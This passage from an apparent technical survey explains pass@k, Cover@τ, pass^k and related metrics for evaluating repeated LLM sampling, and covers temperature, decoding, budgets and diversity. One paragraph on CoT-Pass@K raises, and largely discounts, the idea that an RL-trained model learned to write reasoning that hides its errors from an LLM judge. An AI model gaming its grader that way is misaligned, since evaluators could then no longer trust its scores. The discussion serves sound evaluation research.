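Adding more problems to the benchmark doesn't remove the difficulty either. Singh and Singh show that with n samples per problem, the counts of successes determine only the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ. Pass@k for a larger k also depends on higher powers, and many different distributions share the first n averages but differ in the rest. With one sample per problem, for example, the counts determine only pass@1. If pass@1 is 20%, pass@10 could be anything from 20% to 89%, the values for models B and A in the earlier example. More samples per problem narrow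 the range. Singh and Singh don't object to forecasts based on a fitted curve, but they want the full range of values compatible with the counts shown alongside the forecasts.

This also limits the tests of forecasting methods. Kazdan and colleagues note that 10,000 attempts can't measure success probabilities below about 0.0001, and that large developers would need forecasts for values of k several orders of magnitude larger than those in the study. Problems or harmful requests with success probabilities of one in a million would hardly affect any of the published tests, but they could matter a lot to a company whose model answers billions of prompts.

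### A small model many times or a large model once

Each sample from a larger model takes more computation, so comparing models at equal k can be misleading. Brown and colleagues also compared their two Llama models at equal amounts of computation. The 8-billion-parameter model had higher coverage at every compute budget on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH, while the 70-billion-parameter model was almost always the better choice on CodeContests.

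The sideways shift between curves suggests why, on a given task, the same model tends to give higher coverage at nearly every computation budget. The larger model needs roughly nine times as much computation per token. The smaller one therefore uses less computation in total if it needs five times as many samples to reach a given coverage, and more if it needs twenty times as many. When the curves are shifted copies of each other, this ratio of sample counts is about the same at every level of coverage. The ratio has no finite value for a model that never succeeds, like the Pythia models on CodeContests.

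Brown and colleagues also compared prices on SWE-bench Lite, using the same software to run each model. Five attempts per bug with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total. One attempt per bug with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. The models and prices are from 2024, and the cheaper option needs tests to identify which of the five attempts worked.

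A developer can also use computation for training instead of sampling. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, studies this choice in a model that can be solved exactly. A linear predictor learns from noisy examples, some much noisier than others, and an attempt succeeds if a fresh noisy value falls close enough to the prediction. With little training data, the predictor's errors determine how fast the failure rate falls with k. More data makes the decline steeper until the noise in the hardest examples sets the limit. Levi concludes that a developer should train until the decline stops getting steeper, then use further computation for repeated attempts.

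Simulations and two small experiments on real data, one of them in mathematics, supported this. But the result may not hold for all kinds of training. Decugis and colleagues found that a common reinforcement learning method reduced the exponent on SWE-bench Verified from 0.39 to 0.34, because it improved performance on the easier problems more than on the hardest ones.

### Dividing a budget among many problems

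Pass@k gives every problem the same number of attempts. Someone with a thousand bugs to fix and a fixed budget may prefer to divide the attempts unequally. For such cases, Meir and colleagues use coverage at cost, the expected number of different problems solved for a given total number of attempts, tokens or dollars. Coverage at cost depends on both the model and the rule for deciding which problem to try next.

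Meir and colleagues show that trying one problem until the model solves it, then moving to the next, works very badly when the power-law exponent b is below 1. A few extremely hard problems use up so many attempts that the average number needed per problem is infinite. The number of problems solved grows only in proportion to t^b, where t is the total number of attempts. With the Beta(0.5, 1) distribution, 10,000 attempts would solve only about 70 problems.

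Their alternative, Reset-and-Discard, tries every problem once, removes those it has solved, then tries each of the others once more, and so on. With at least 10,000 problems whose success rates follow the same Beta(0.5, 1) distribution, 10,000 attempts would solve about 3,300. The method works because a failure is evidence that a problem is hard. The next attempt has a 33% chance of success on an untried problem, 20% after one failure, and about 4% after ten, so an attempt is always more likely to succeed on an untried problem than on one that has already failed. Meir and colleagues prove that, for independent attempts at problems whose difficulty is unknown in advance, no other rule does better on average.

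With a limited set of N problems, the method has solved about N × pass@n of them after n rounds. The expected number of attempts is

$$N\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\left(1-\text{pass@}k\right),$$

with pass@0 equal to zero, because each round includes only the problems still unsolved. For Beta(0.5, 1), a hundred rounds solve 91% of the problems with an average of about 17 attempts each.

Meir and colleagues applied both rules to the recorded SWE-bench Lite attempts, leaving out 34 bugs with unreliable tests. Reset-and-Discard needed 182 attempts to solve 10% of the bugs, while the one-at-a-time rule needed 6,448. To solve 25%, they needed 922 and 16,165 attempts, respectively. Across all the targets tried, the one-at-a-time rule needed between 17 and 36 times as many attempts as Reset-and-Discard.

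The savings are large partly because the one-at-a-time rule is so wasteful. It stays with a hopeless bug until it has used all 250 recorded attempts. Taking the bugs in order but giving up on each after 20 failures would do much better, with the same expected coverage and cost as twenty rounds of Reset-and-Discard. Working in rounds avoids having to choose the limit in advance, and it solves the easy bugs first, which helps if the money runs out early.

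Meir and colleagues also found that Llama-3.1-8B with Reset-and-Discard cost less in dollars on HumanEval than two larger models. But the larger models used the one-at-a-time rule, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the saving came from the choice of model. Meir and colleagues suggest running the small model in rounds first and sending only the problems it fails on to a larger one.

All of this assumes that the aim is to solve as many problems as possible, and that a check after each attempt shows which problems are solved and can be removed. If someone needs the answer to one particular hard problem, there are no attempts to reallocate from other problems, and the expected number of attempts is still 1/p.

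## Lucky guesses, faulty checks and reliability

Pass@k gives credit for a prompt if any of the k responses passes the check, even by luck. If a model picks at random among 30 possible answers to a question, a hundred attempts will include the right one at least once about 97% of the time. Answers to the AIME, an American high-school contest used in many evaluations, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time, and a model that can rule out most of the numbers would do much better.

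Yue and colleagues acknowledge this problem for mathematics. They consider it negligible for code, because a program is very unlikely to pass a whole suite of unit tests by luck.

### A benchmark with thirty answers

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries*, looked for this effect in probability problems from OMEGA, a collection of computer-generated mathematics problems. They compared a base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is already instruction-tuned, with several versions trained further by RLVR. On test problems similar to the training problems, where the answers took only 30 different values, the base model reached full coverage at 8,192 samples.

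Dragoi and colleagues also tested the models on problems that differed from the training set. All the models had a low pass@1 on these problems, and the base model had much higher coverage than the trained ones at large k. Most of this coverage came from problems that the base model almost never got right. When they counted only problems with a success rate of at least 2.5%, the base model's coverage fell sharply.

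They conclude that pass@k at large k mixes ability with chance. That is plausible, but they checked only final answers, so they can't say how many of the rare successes were guesses. A model that reasons its way to the answer once in a thousand attempts would also almost always succeed at least once in 8,192 attempts. A 2.5% threshold doesn't necessarily exclude guessing either, because guessing at random among 30 values has a success rate of 3.3% on every problem. The threshold has to be higher than the success rate of guessing alone.

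### Requiring a minimum success rate

Cover@τ, the measure that Dragoi and colleagues propose, is the share of prompts whose success probability is at least τ. For m prompts,

$$\text{Cover@}\tau=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\{p_i\ge\tau\},$$

where the indicator **1** is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A low threshold shows how many prompts the model can sometimes get right, and a high one shows how many it gets right consistently.

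Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. To see why, take one prompt with success probability p. Its chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is zero at p = 0 and has derivative k(1 − p)^(k−1). Integrating the derivative from 0 to p therefore gives the chance back:

$$1-(1-p)^k=\int_0^p k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,d\tau.$$

The indicator is zero for every threshold above p, so including it as a factor lets the integral run up to 1 without changing its value. The average of the indicators over all the prompts is Cover@τ, which gives

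$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\;d\tau.$$

The weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1) are the density of a Beta(1, k) distribution, so they integrate to one. At k = 1 all thresholds have equal weight, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. As k grows, the weight moves towards low thresholds. Thresholds below 0.2 have 89% of the weight at k = 10, and those below 0.05 have 99% at k = 100. In the limit of large k, all the weight is just above zero, and pass@k becomes the share of prompts on which the model has any chance of success.

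In the earlier example, model A had a success probability of 0.2 on every prompt. Its Cover@τ is 100% up to τ = 0.2 and zero above that, so its pass@10 equals the total weight that pass@10 gives to thresholds below 0.2, which is 89%. Model B, which always succeeded on a fifth of the prompts and never on the rest, has a Cover@τ of 20% at every threshold above zero. Model A has the higher pass@k whenever k is above 1, but model B has the higher Cover@τ at any threshold above 0.2.

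Dragoi and colleagues found a milder version of this contrast between two RLVR algorithms, GRPO and its variant GSPO. On OMEGA problems that differed from the training set, averaged over five tasks, pass@1 was almost the same for the two models, at 17.9% for GRPO and 18.0% for GSPO. GRPO led by 22.7% to 20.3% at a threshold of 0.2, but GSPO led by 15.4% to 12.0% at 0.8. The base model scored 14.9% at 0.2 and only 1.1% at 0.8.

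If one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass@k is at least as high for every k. The reverse is not true, as models A and B show, so Dragoi and colleagues call Cover@τ the more informative measure. It is more informative than pass@k at a single k, but pass@k for every k would determine the whole distribution of success probabilities, and with it the Cover@τ curve. The practical advantage of Cover@τ is that it shows directly how many prompts meet a given standard.

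Cover@τ is hard to estimate at low thresholds, because the evaluator has to use the observed success rate c/n in place of p. With 100 samples per prompt, meeting a threshold of 2.5% takes at least three successes. A prompt with a true success probability of 3% gets fewer than three 42% of the time, while one with 2% gets three or more 32% of the time. Thousands of samples per prompt would make such mistakes much rarer.

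### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

A success rate based on final answers can include answers that a model reached by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the 2024 AIME, a problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The base model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square and misplaced the point where its diagonals cross. It then solved the resulting equation and got 480, the correct answer.

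Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response as a success only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (the reasoning written before the answer) are correct. The estimator is the usual one for pass@k, but it uses the number of responses that meet both conditions instead of the number with correct answers.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B, a purely pretrained model, with a version trained by RLVR. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k as k grew, but on CoT-Pass@K it stayed well behind on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every k up to 1,024. The differences were smaller on two easier benchmarks, and the RLVR model was no better on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

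People can't read the reasoning in so many responses, so Wen and colleagues used another language model, with 8 billion parameters, to judge it. This judge rejected some good reasoning and accepted some bad reasoning, and the wrong acceptances matter more as K grows. Suppose 5% of the responses to a problem reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and the judge accepts 2% of those. Each response then has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly accepted, and there is a 64% chance that at least one of 1,024 responses is. If that happens, CoT-Pass@K counts the problem as solved, even if the model never solved it properly.

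To limit such errors, Wen and colleagues ran the judge three times on each response and reported results under three rules, requiring one, two or all three verdicts to be favorable. A judge that overlooks a mistake once is likely to overlook it again, so requiring three favorable verdicts prevents fewer wrong acceptances than it would if the verdicts were independent. They also checked by hand some problems on which the model gave right answers but the judge accepted none of the reasoning, and they agreed with the judge. Because this check covered only reasoning the judge had rejected, it could find wrong rejections but not wrong acceptances.

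The trained model might also have learned to write in a way that hides its mistakes from this judge. Wen and colleagues mention a similar interpretation, that training produced more reasoning in which the judge could find no error. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when they fine-tuned the base model on the trained model's reasoning, it became nearly as accurate as the trained model on new AIME problems, measured by final answers alone.

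### How often right answers come from bad reasoning

In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) reported a large gap between right answers and valid reasoning. They used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, with a prompt that suppresses its usual long reasoning. From 250 of the harder MATH problems, they took the 50 that the model had failed in all of its first 64 attempts, then examined another 192 attempts at each. The model gave the right answer at least once on 24 of these problems (48%), which pass@192 would count as solved, but it gave an argument that the judge considered valid on only 8 of them (16% of the 50).

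The judge was a larger model that judged each response three times, and the majority verdict counted. When all three verdicts had to agree, the 16% fell to 10%. A bias against short answers is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because when Lin and colleagues gave the judge right answers to easier problems, it accepted 81% of those that the model had written without its long reasoning.

When the prompt let the same model reason at length, with a higher limit on response length, the model gave a right answer on 60% of the 50 problems and a valid argument on 50%. The low figure of 16% therefore reflects the prompt as well as the model. The model had also already failed these problems 64 times, so lucky answers probably made up more of its successes than they would across a whole benchmark.

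Researchers who read the reasoning have found it mostly valid. Brown and colleagues checked 105 responses in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the expected answer to a grade-school problem. The reasoning was valid in 96 and invalid in 6, and the other 3 answered a problem with a wrong answer key. On problems that the model solved in less than a tenth of its attempts, the reasoning was valid in 11 of the 12 responses checked against a correct key.

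For coverage, a problem needs only one valid solution. Yue and colleagues looked for one in harder cases, reading every right-answer response to 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. They found at least one for 24 of the problems.

Yue and colleagues first removed problems from the 2024 AIME that seemed easy to guess. They asked a model to answer each problem without any reasoning, and dropped those it got right occasionally but less than 5% of the time. This left 18 of the 30 problems. The base model solved seven of these in fewer than 5% of its attempts. They found valid reasoning for five of the seven and none for one, and the last was unclear. Five of the six clear cases is encouraging, but with so few problems the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to over 99%.

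These results are compatible with those of Lin and colleagues, because the grade-school problems are much easier and the AIME check left out the problems most open to guessing. With long reasoning allowed, Qwen3-0.6B had a valid argument for 25 of the 30 hard problems it answered correctly, the same proportion as five out of six. Lucky answers seem to be a serious problem when a model has little room to reason and the problems are very hard for it, and a smaller one otherwise.

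Careful readers can disagree about what counts as valid reasoning. Yue and colleagues print one of the base model's AIME responses as an example of correct reasoning. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model sets up the right equation, but gives one sum as 1,924 instead of 2,024 and another as 805 instead of 905. It then subtracts one from the other, so the errors cancel and it gets the correct answer, 73. A strict judge would reject this response, while a judge interested in the method might accept it, so CoT-Pass@K depends on the standard the judge applies.

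### Errors in tests and answer keys

Unit tests make guessing much harder, but they can be wrong too. In 2024, Brown and colleagues audited the tests they had used to measure coverage. They found that 34 of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite, or 11.3%, had flaky tests, which could pass a program on one run and fail it on the next. For 30 of those 34 bugs, even the benchmark's own fix sometimes failed.

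Of the 122 CodeContests problems with Python solutions, 35 had tests that rejected at least one solution the dataset lists as correct. Some of these problems allow several correct outputs, but their tests accept only one. Others have automatically generated test inputs that break the problem's rules, such as a zero where the description specifies a positive number.

Apart from their effect on which response a system returns, these errors change the coverage that an evaluator measures. If the tests reject a share r of good responses and accept a share f of bad ones, the measured success probability is

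$$p' = p(1-r)+(1-p)f.$$

As k grows, wrong rejections matter less and wrong acceptances matter more. Suppose p is 5% and the tests reject half of the good programs at random. Pass@1 falls from 5% to 2.5%, but pass@100 falls only from 99% to 92%. If a model can't solve a problem at all but the tests accept one in a thousand of its programs, the measured pass@1 is 0.1%, while pass@1,000 is 63%.

Flaky tests can lead an evaluator to accept many faulty programs. If a faulty program passes 5% of the time and the evaluator tests each of 250 such programs once, at least one will almost certainly pass. Brown and colleagues ran the flaky tests 11 times on each solution and used the majority result, which would reduce the chance of accepting each such program to less than 1 in 100,000. They also repeated the analysis without the 34 bugs that had flaky tests and found a similar coverage curve, so flakiness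 doesn't explain the large gains they reported.

When an answer key is wrong, more samples can make a score less accurate. Brown and colleagues found a grade-school problem about a man who loses $5 on one horse race, wins $11 on the next, and loses $16.50 on the third. His average loss is $3.50 per race, but the key has $3. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave the key's answer in 10,000 attempts, so this was the only problem in the sample it appeared unable to solve. The smaller 8-billion-parameter model sometimes answered $3 and got credit for it.

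### When every attempt has to succeed

Many uses of a model involve no check at all, and a single bad response can do harm. A company whose model handles the same kind of booking every day needs it to succeed every time. The corresponding measure is pass^k, the chance that all k independent responses to a prompt are good, averaged over the prompts:

$$\text{pass}^k=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i^{\,k}.$$

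If a model has a 0.8 probability of success on each attempt at a prompt, at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds more than 99.99% of the time, but all eight succeed only about 17% of the time.

For a given pass@1, success probabilities that vary more across prompts lower pass@k but raise pass^k. Model B's pass^10 is 20%, because it never fails on the prompts it can solve, while Model A's is about one in ten million. Pass^k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over the thresholds τ, with weights kτ^(k−1) that favour high thresholds more as k grows.

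G-Pass@k is the chance that at least a share τ of k responses are good. It equals pass@k when only one response must be good, equals pass^k when all must be, and also covers the cases in between. As Dragoi and colleagues explain, Junnan Liu and colleagues introduced it in 2024 to measure how stable a model's performance is. The table shows the chance of meeting each of four such requirements with eight attempts.

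| Success probability | At least 1 of 8 | At least 4 of 8 | At least 6 of 8 | All 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83.2% | 5.6% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 63.7% | 14.5% | 0.4% |
| 0.8 | over 99.99% | 99.0% | 79.7% | 16.8% |
| 0.99 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 99.99% | 92.3% |

With many attempts, the observed share of good responses settles near p, so G-Pass@k approaches Cover@τ unless some prompts have a success probability of exactly τ. With few attempts, G-Pass@k also reflects the luck a user would experience. A prompt with a success probability of 0.8 always meets a threshold of 0.75 under Cover@τ, but about one in five batches of eight attempts contains fewer than the six good responses needed to meet it.

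The same arithmetic makes rare unwanted outputs likely over many uses. An output that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 responses has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 uses and a 99% chance in 50,000.

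## Comparing generation methods by the best response they produce

Changing the temperature, the wording of the prompt or the decoding rule can change coverage even with the same model. Evaluators can use pass@k to find which generation method works best for a given number of attempts. The best method is often not the one with the highest pass@1.

### Why the best temperature depends on k

In the Codex experiments, the best temperature was higher for pass@100 than for pass@1. The best temperature for a benchmark can change with k only because prompts respond differently to temperature. If each independent attempt at a single prompt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises with p, so the temperature with the highest p is best for every k. As Jeong (2026) points out in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*,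 the usual explanation that more attempts reward variety is therefore incomplete.

A small increase in a prompt's success probability p raises its chance of at least one success in k attempts by about k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that increase. With k = 10, raising p by one percentage point adds 0.75 points to that chance when p is 25%, but less than 0.003 points when p is 60%, because ten attempts almost always solve the easier prompt already. A setting that helps on hard prompts and hurts on easy ones can therefore lower pass@1 while raising pass@k.

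In Jeong's worked example, half the prompts are easy, with a success probability of 0.60 − 0.30t at temperature t, and half are hard, with a success probability of 0.25 + 0.15t. A temperature of zero gives the best pass@1, 42.5%. For k = 10, the best temperature is about 0.67, which lowers pass@1 to 37.5% but raises pass@10 from 97.2% to 99.0%. The best temperature can also fall as k rises. In another of Jeong's examples, it falls from 1 to 0.42 because the prompts that are easier at low temperatures become the harder ones at high temperatures.

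Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how the probability of a correct response, p, changes with temperature on real prompts. They used four models on programming, mathematics and multiple-choice reasoning questions, and typically drew 1,500 responses per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For almost every question, p had a single peak. At a temperature of zero the model always gives the same response. If that response is right, p starts at 1 and falls as the temperature rises. If it is wrong, p starts at 0, climbs to a peak and then falls towards zero. Some randomness therefore helps when the model's most probable response is wrong. Once the temperature is above every question's peak, raising it further lowers p for every question, so pass@1 and pass@k both fall.

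Temperature matters most for questions with a success probability near 1/k. The model usually solves much easier questions at any reasonable temperature and rarely solves much harder ones. At k = 100, temperature matters most for success probabilities between about 0.2% and 3%. A developer should therefore tune the temperature for the number of attempts they plan to make. Orly and colleagues also found that tuning it on questions with a rather different mix of difficulty usually lowers performance only slightly.

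### Other ways of changing the token distribution

Min-p sampling, an alternative to top-p, keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most probable token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the cutoff is 9% when the top token has a probability of 90%, and 2% when it has 20%, so more tokens remain when the probability is spread more widely. Both rules remove improbable tokens that might ruin a response, but they also prevent any good response that contains one of those tokens.

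Ji, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex*, designed a rule for the case where someone plans to draw K responses. At each step, their best-of-K decoding chooses the next-token distribution q that maximises

$$\sum_v q(v)\,s(v)\;-\;a\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\;+\;b\sum_v w(v)\left[1-(1-q(v))^K\right].$$

Here s(v) is the model's score for token v, p is the model's own distribution, and a, b and the weights w(v) are settings. The KL term penalises distributions far from p. The bracketed expression is the chance that token v appears at least once in K draws at that point, so the last term rewards spreading probability over several plausible tokens.

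On 500 MATH problems with Qwen2.5-7B, using only the KL term gave a pass@1 of 64.4% and a pass@16 of 88.4%. Using only a version of the last term that favours less obvious tokens gave 56.0% and 91.0%. Combining them gave 64.4% and 90.0%, which matches the KL term's pass@1 and keeps most of the other term's gain in pass@16, though that is only eight more problems solved than with the KL term alone. Across the main experiments, methods that needed the iterative calculation took between 1.13 and 2.88 times as long as ordinary decoding. With the same computation, ordinary decoding could produce between 18 and 46 responses instead of 16.

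Best-of-K decoding rewards variety among tokens, but it still draws its K responses independently. Jeong's argument applies to them too, so on any single prompt the method helps only if it raises the probability that each response succeeds.

### Mixing several settings

Attempts don't all have to use the same setting. If k₁ attempts use one setting, k₂ use another, and so on, the chance of at least one success on a prompt is

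$$1-\prod_j (1-p_j)^{k_j},$$

where p_j is the success probability under setting j. The formula also covers attempts divided among different prompts or different models. To estimate it without bias, an evaluator multiplies the settings' estimated chances of failure, each calculated from that setting's own samples.

On any one prompt, a mixture of settings can't do better than the best setting in it, so mixing helps only when different settings suit different prompts. Mixing also limits the damage from choosing a bad setting, because k attempts split evenly between two settings do at least as well as k/2 attempts with either one alone.

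Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) reported in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* that mixing temperatures from 0 to 1.2 gave 7.3 points more coverage than a fixed temperature of 0.6, averaged over four Qwen3 models and five benchmarks. But the mixture used about 12,300 responses per question, and the fixed temperature only 1,024. For one model on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, they also drew 13,312 responses at a single temperature. The mixture's advantage was then 6.7 points, or two problems, compared with 13.3 points when the numbers of responses were unequal.

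Wu and colleagues explain the advantage by arguing that the model can solve some hard problems only at particular temperatures. In one of their examples, the model solved a problem in 2 of 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and in none at 0.9. This example is weak evidence, because if the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, all 1,024 attempts at 0.9 would still fail about 14% of the time.

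Orly and colleagues calculated the best possible mixture of temperatures for each k. Compared with any fixed temperature, the mixture did about 10% better for at least some values of k, but its advantage was much smaller when they chose the best single temperature for each k. Splitting the attempts evenly between two temperatures halves the number made at each. For two hard questions with different best temperatures, this is worthwhile only if a compromise temperature gives each question less than half its peak success probability. A compromise usually does better than that when the questions are similarly difficult. A mixture is most useful when there is no time to tune the temperature.

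### Responses that depend on one another

Diverse decoding generates several responses together and makes them differ from one another. Suppose a model has five approaches to a problem, picks each one a fifth of the time, and only one works. Five independent attempts include the working approach 67% of the time, while five attempts that each use a different approach always include it. The average quality of a response is the same in both cases.

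The standard pass@k estimator is unsuitable for methods that plan their responses as a set. It averages over subsets of the n responses generated, but five responses picked from a planned set of 25 may differ from the set the method would produce if asked for five. An evaluator therefore has to generate several complete sets of each size.

*Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (Shi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) introduces SemDiD, which runs several searches at once, one for each response it will return. A small additional model converts each partial response into a vector that represents its meaning. The searches start in different directions in the space of these vectors and then avoid getting close to one another. SemDiD also discards any continuation whose probability falls too low. With Qwen-2.5-3B and 25 responses per question, it improved coverage over earlier methods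 by between 1.4% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and 5.2% on MMLU-Pro+. On a set of mathematics problems, its coverage was 86.1%, compared with 71.2% for ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1.5.

In these comparisons, each method returns the same number of responses. SemDiD also generates partial responses that it discards, so its advantage with equal compute is probably smaller. The two benchmarks at the ends of the range are multiple-choice tests, where making the responses differ can raise the chance of a lucky guess.

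### When quality is a matter of degree

There are two natural ways to extend pass@k to responses that aren't simply right or wrong, such as stories or advice, if a grader scores each response.

Threshold coverage is the chance that at least one of k responses scores above a chosen threshold t. If F_i(t) is the probability that a single response to prompt i scores t or less, then for m prompts

$$\text{threshold coverage}_k(t)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-F_i(t)^k\right].$$

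This is pass@k with "good" defined as scoring above t, so the same estimator works.

The expected best score is the average, over prompts, of the highest score among k responses. For scores between 0 and 1, it equals the area under the threshold coverage curve from t = 0 to t = 1. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this relationship and notes that the expected best score reduces to pass@k when every score is 0 or 1. Threshold coverage suits tasks with a clear minimum standard. The expected best score uses the whole scale, but transforming the scores can change which method ranks first, even if all responses stay in the same order.

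To estimate the expected best score from n responses, sort the scores from lowest to highest, s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ sₙ. Score sᵢ is the highest in a set of k responses if the set contains response i and takes its other k − 1 members from the i − 1 responses ranked below it. There are $\binom{i-1}{k-1}$ such sets out of $\binom{n}{k}$, so the average highest score over all the sets is

$$\widehat{\text{best}}_k=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,s_i.$$

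Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, prove that this estimator is unbiased because, as with the pass@k estimator, each set consists of k independent responses. If five responses score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 and k is 2, the scores 4, 5, 7 and 9 have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the estimate is 7.1. *ProofOptimizer* (2025), which trains models to simplify proofs, uses the same formula and obtains the expected lowest score by reversing the signs.

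The highest score has a weight of k/n. When k is half of n, a single response accounts for half the weight, so k should again be well below n.

If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best score among 100 samples is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and among 10,000 samples it is about 3.9. The table compares a method whose scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 with a method that has a lower mean and a larger standard deviation.

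| Responses | Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | Mean −0.5, standard deviation 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.76 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.51 |

The more variable method produces the higher-scoring best response once each method generates more than about 13 responses. Real scores may not closely follow a normal distribution that far from the mean, and a small sample shows little about how the best of 10,000 would score.

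A response's rank among others from the same method can't replace its score when comparing methods, because the best of N responses has the same average rank whether the method is good or bad. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) scales ranks to lie between 0 and 1 and shows that this average is N/(N + 1), apart from a small effect of ties.

### Variety among acceptable responses

Coverage differs from diversity because it depends only on whether at least one response is correct. Twenty copies of one correct proof therefore give full coverage, and twenty different wrong proofs give none. Shi and colleagues show a grade-school problem for which 22 of 100 responses were correct, spread over nine of ten clusters of similar responses. Someone who needs only one correct answer gains almost nothing from this variety, since at that rate 25 independent attempts would include a correct one 99.8%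 of the time. Variety is useful in itself when users have different tastes, or when a later test might reject a whole type of response.

A measure of diversity can be misleading if it ignores quality. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count only responses whose quality exceeds 95% of the average for ordinary sampling on the same prompt. They compute the Vendi score of these responses, an effective number of different responses, which is 1 if all the responses are identical and n if n responses have nothing in common.

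In this method, the model first lists the decisions that will shape a response, such as a story's setting and main character. For each decision in turn, the model lists several options, and a random number generator picks one. The model then writes a response that fits all the choices. When the model picked from its own lists instead, it favoured options near the middle, and quality-gated diversity on chat prompts fell by half.

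The table shows quality-gated diversity for 128 responses per prompt from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The high-temperature settings limited sampling to the 20 most probable tokens at each step.

| Method | Chat | Creative writing | Image descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 2.41 | 5.25 | 4.01 |
| Temperature 3 | 3.46 | 0.44 | 4.93 |
| Temperature 5 | 2.15 | 0.03 | 4.99 |
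| Gacha Decoding | 10.08 | 9.44 | 9.23 |

The Vendi score is at least 1 if any response passes the quality gate, so an average of 0.03 at a temperature of 5 means that for at least 97% of the writing prompts, none of the 128 responses passed. Without the gate, these responses could have scored as very diverse.

With Claude Opus 4.8 on chat prompts, about 55 Gacha responses were as varied as 256 responses from the next-best method, which asks the model for a list of different answers. But each Gacha response needs several calls to the model, so the reduction in tokens must be smaller than the reduction in responses. The quality gate is also close to the average quality of ordinary samples, so the results measure how many different acceptable responses a method finds, not how good its best response is.

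Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, studied how to choose among 18 open models. Their measure, diversity coverage, removes repeated answers, adds up the quality scores of the rest, and divides the sum by the highest total possible for the same number of answers. Many mediocre answers can outscore one excellent answer, so diversity coverage is not a form of pass@k.

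On a set of real user prompts, with 50 answers to each, the best single model reached 23.8%. Choosing the best model for each prompt with hindsight would have reached 33.0%, but part of that gain is luck, because the same scores determine both the choice and the result. Liu and colleagues trained a router, a small model that predicts from the prompt which of the 18 models will do best, and it reached 26.3%. The best single model gave more distinct answers on average than the models the router chose (42.6 against 38.1), but of lower quality. The router took two to three times as long, because the best single model was very small and the router often chose larger ones.

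The wording of the prompt mattered more than the router. The best single model for each prompt style reached 18.5% when the prompt asked for one answer at a time, 19.7% for two, and 23.8% for as many as possible. Average quality was lower with the long lists and declined over the course of a list.

### How preference training affects variety

Preference training rewards responses that people or a learned judge prefer, which could easily make a model's responses more alike. Geng and colleagues cite several studies that found less variety after post-training, including work by West and Potts and by Murthy, Ullman and Hu. Geng and colleagues themselves compare Qwen 3.5 models of different sizes, not a base model with its post-trained version, so they can't isolate the effect of post-training.

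The data show why the quality gate matters. For chat and image descriptions, ordinary sampling tended to give less variety with models that were better at following instructions. For creative writing, the models worst and best at following instructions had nearly the same ungated Vendi scores, 5.85 and 5.79, but quality-gated diversity was higher for the better models because more of their stories were good enough to count. Preference training could similarly reduce overall variety while increasing the number of different responses worth reading.

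The effect of preference training on the best of k responses depends on how much it raises the average score and how much it narrows the spread. Suppose a base model's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and training raises the mean to 1 and reduces the standard deviation to 0.6. The trained model then has the higher expected best score up to about 100 responses, and the base model does beyond that. Variety scores alone can't show whether real models behave this way on open-ended tasks. Testing this would require plotting the expected best score against k for a base model and its preference-trained version, using the same grader. The dispute about RLVR in mathematics and code concerns a similar crossover.

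### Making the comparison fair

Every method should get the same number of tokens, including those it uses for plans, lists of options and discarded partial responses. Any extra models it runs also count towards its compute. Comparing methods at equal numbers of responses is fair only if each response takes about the same compute.

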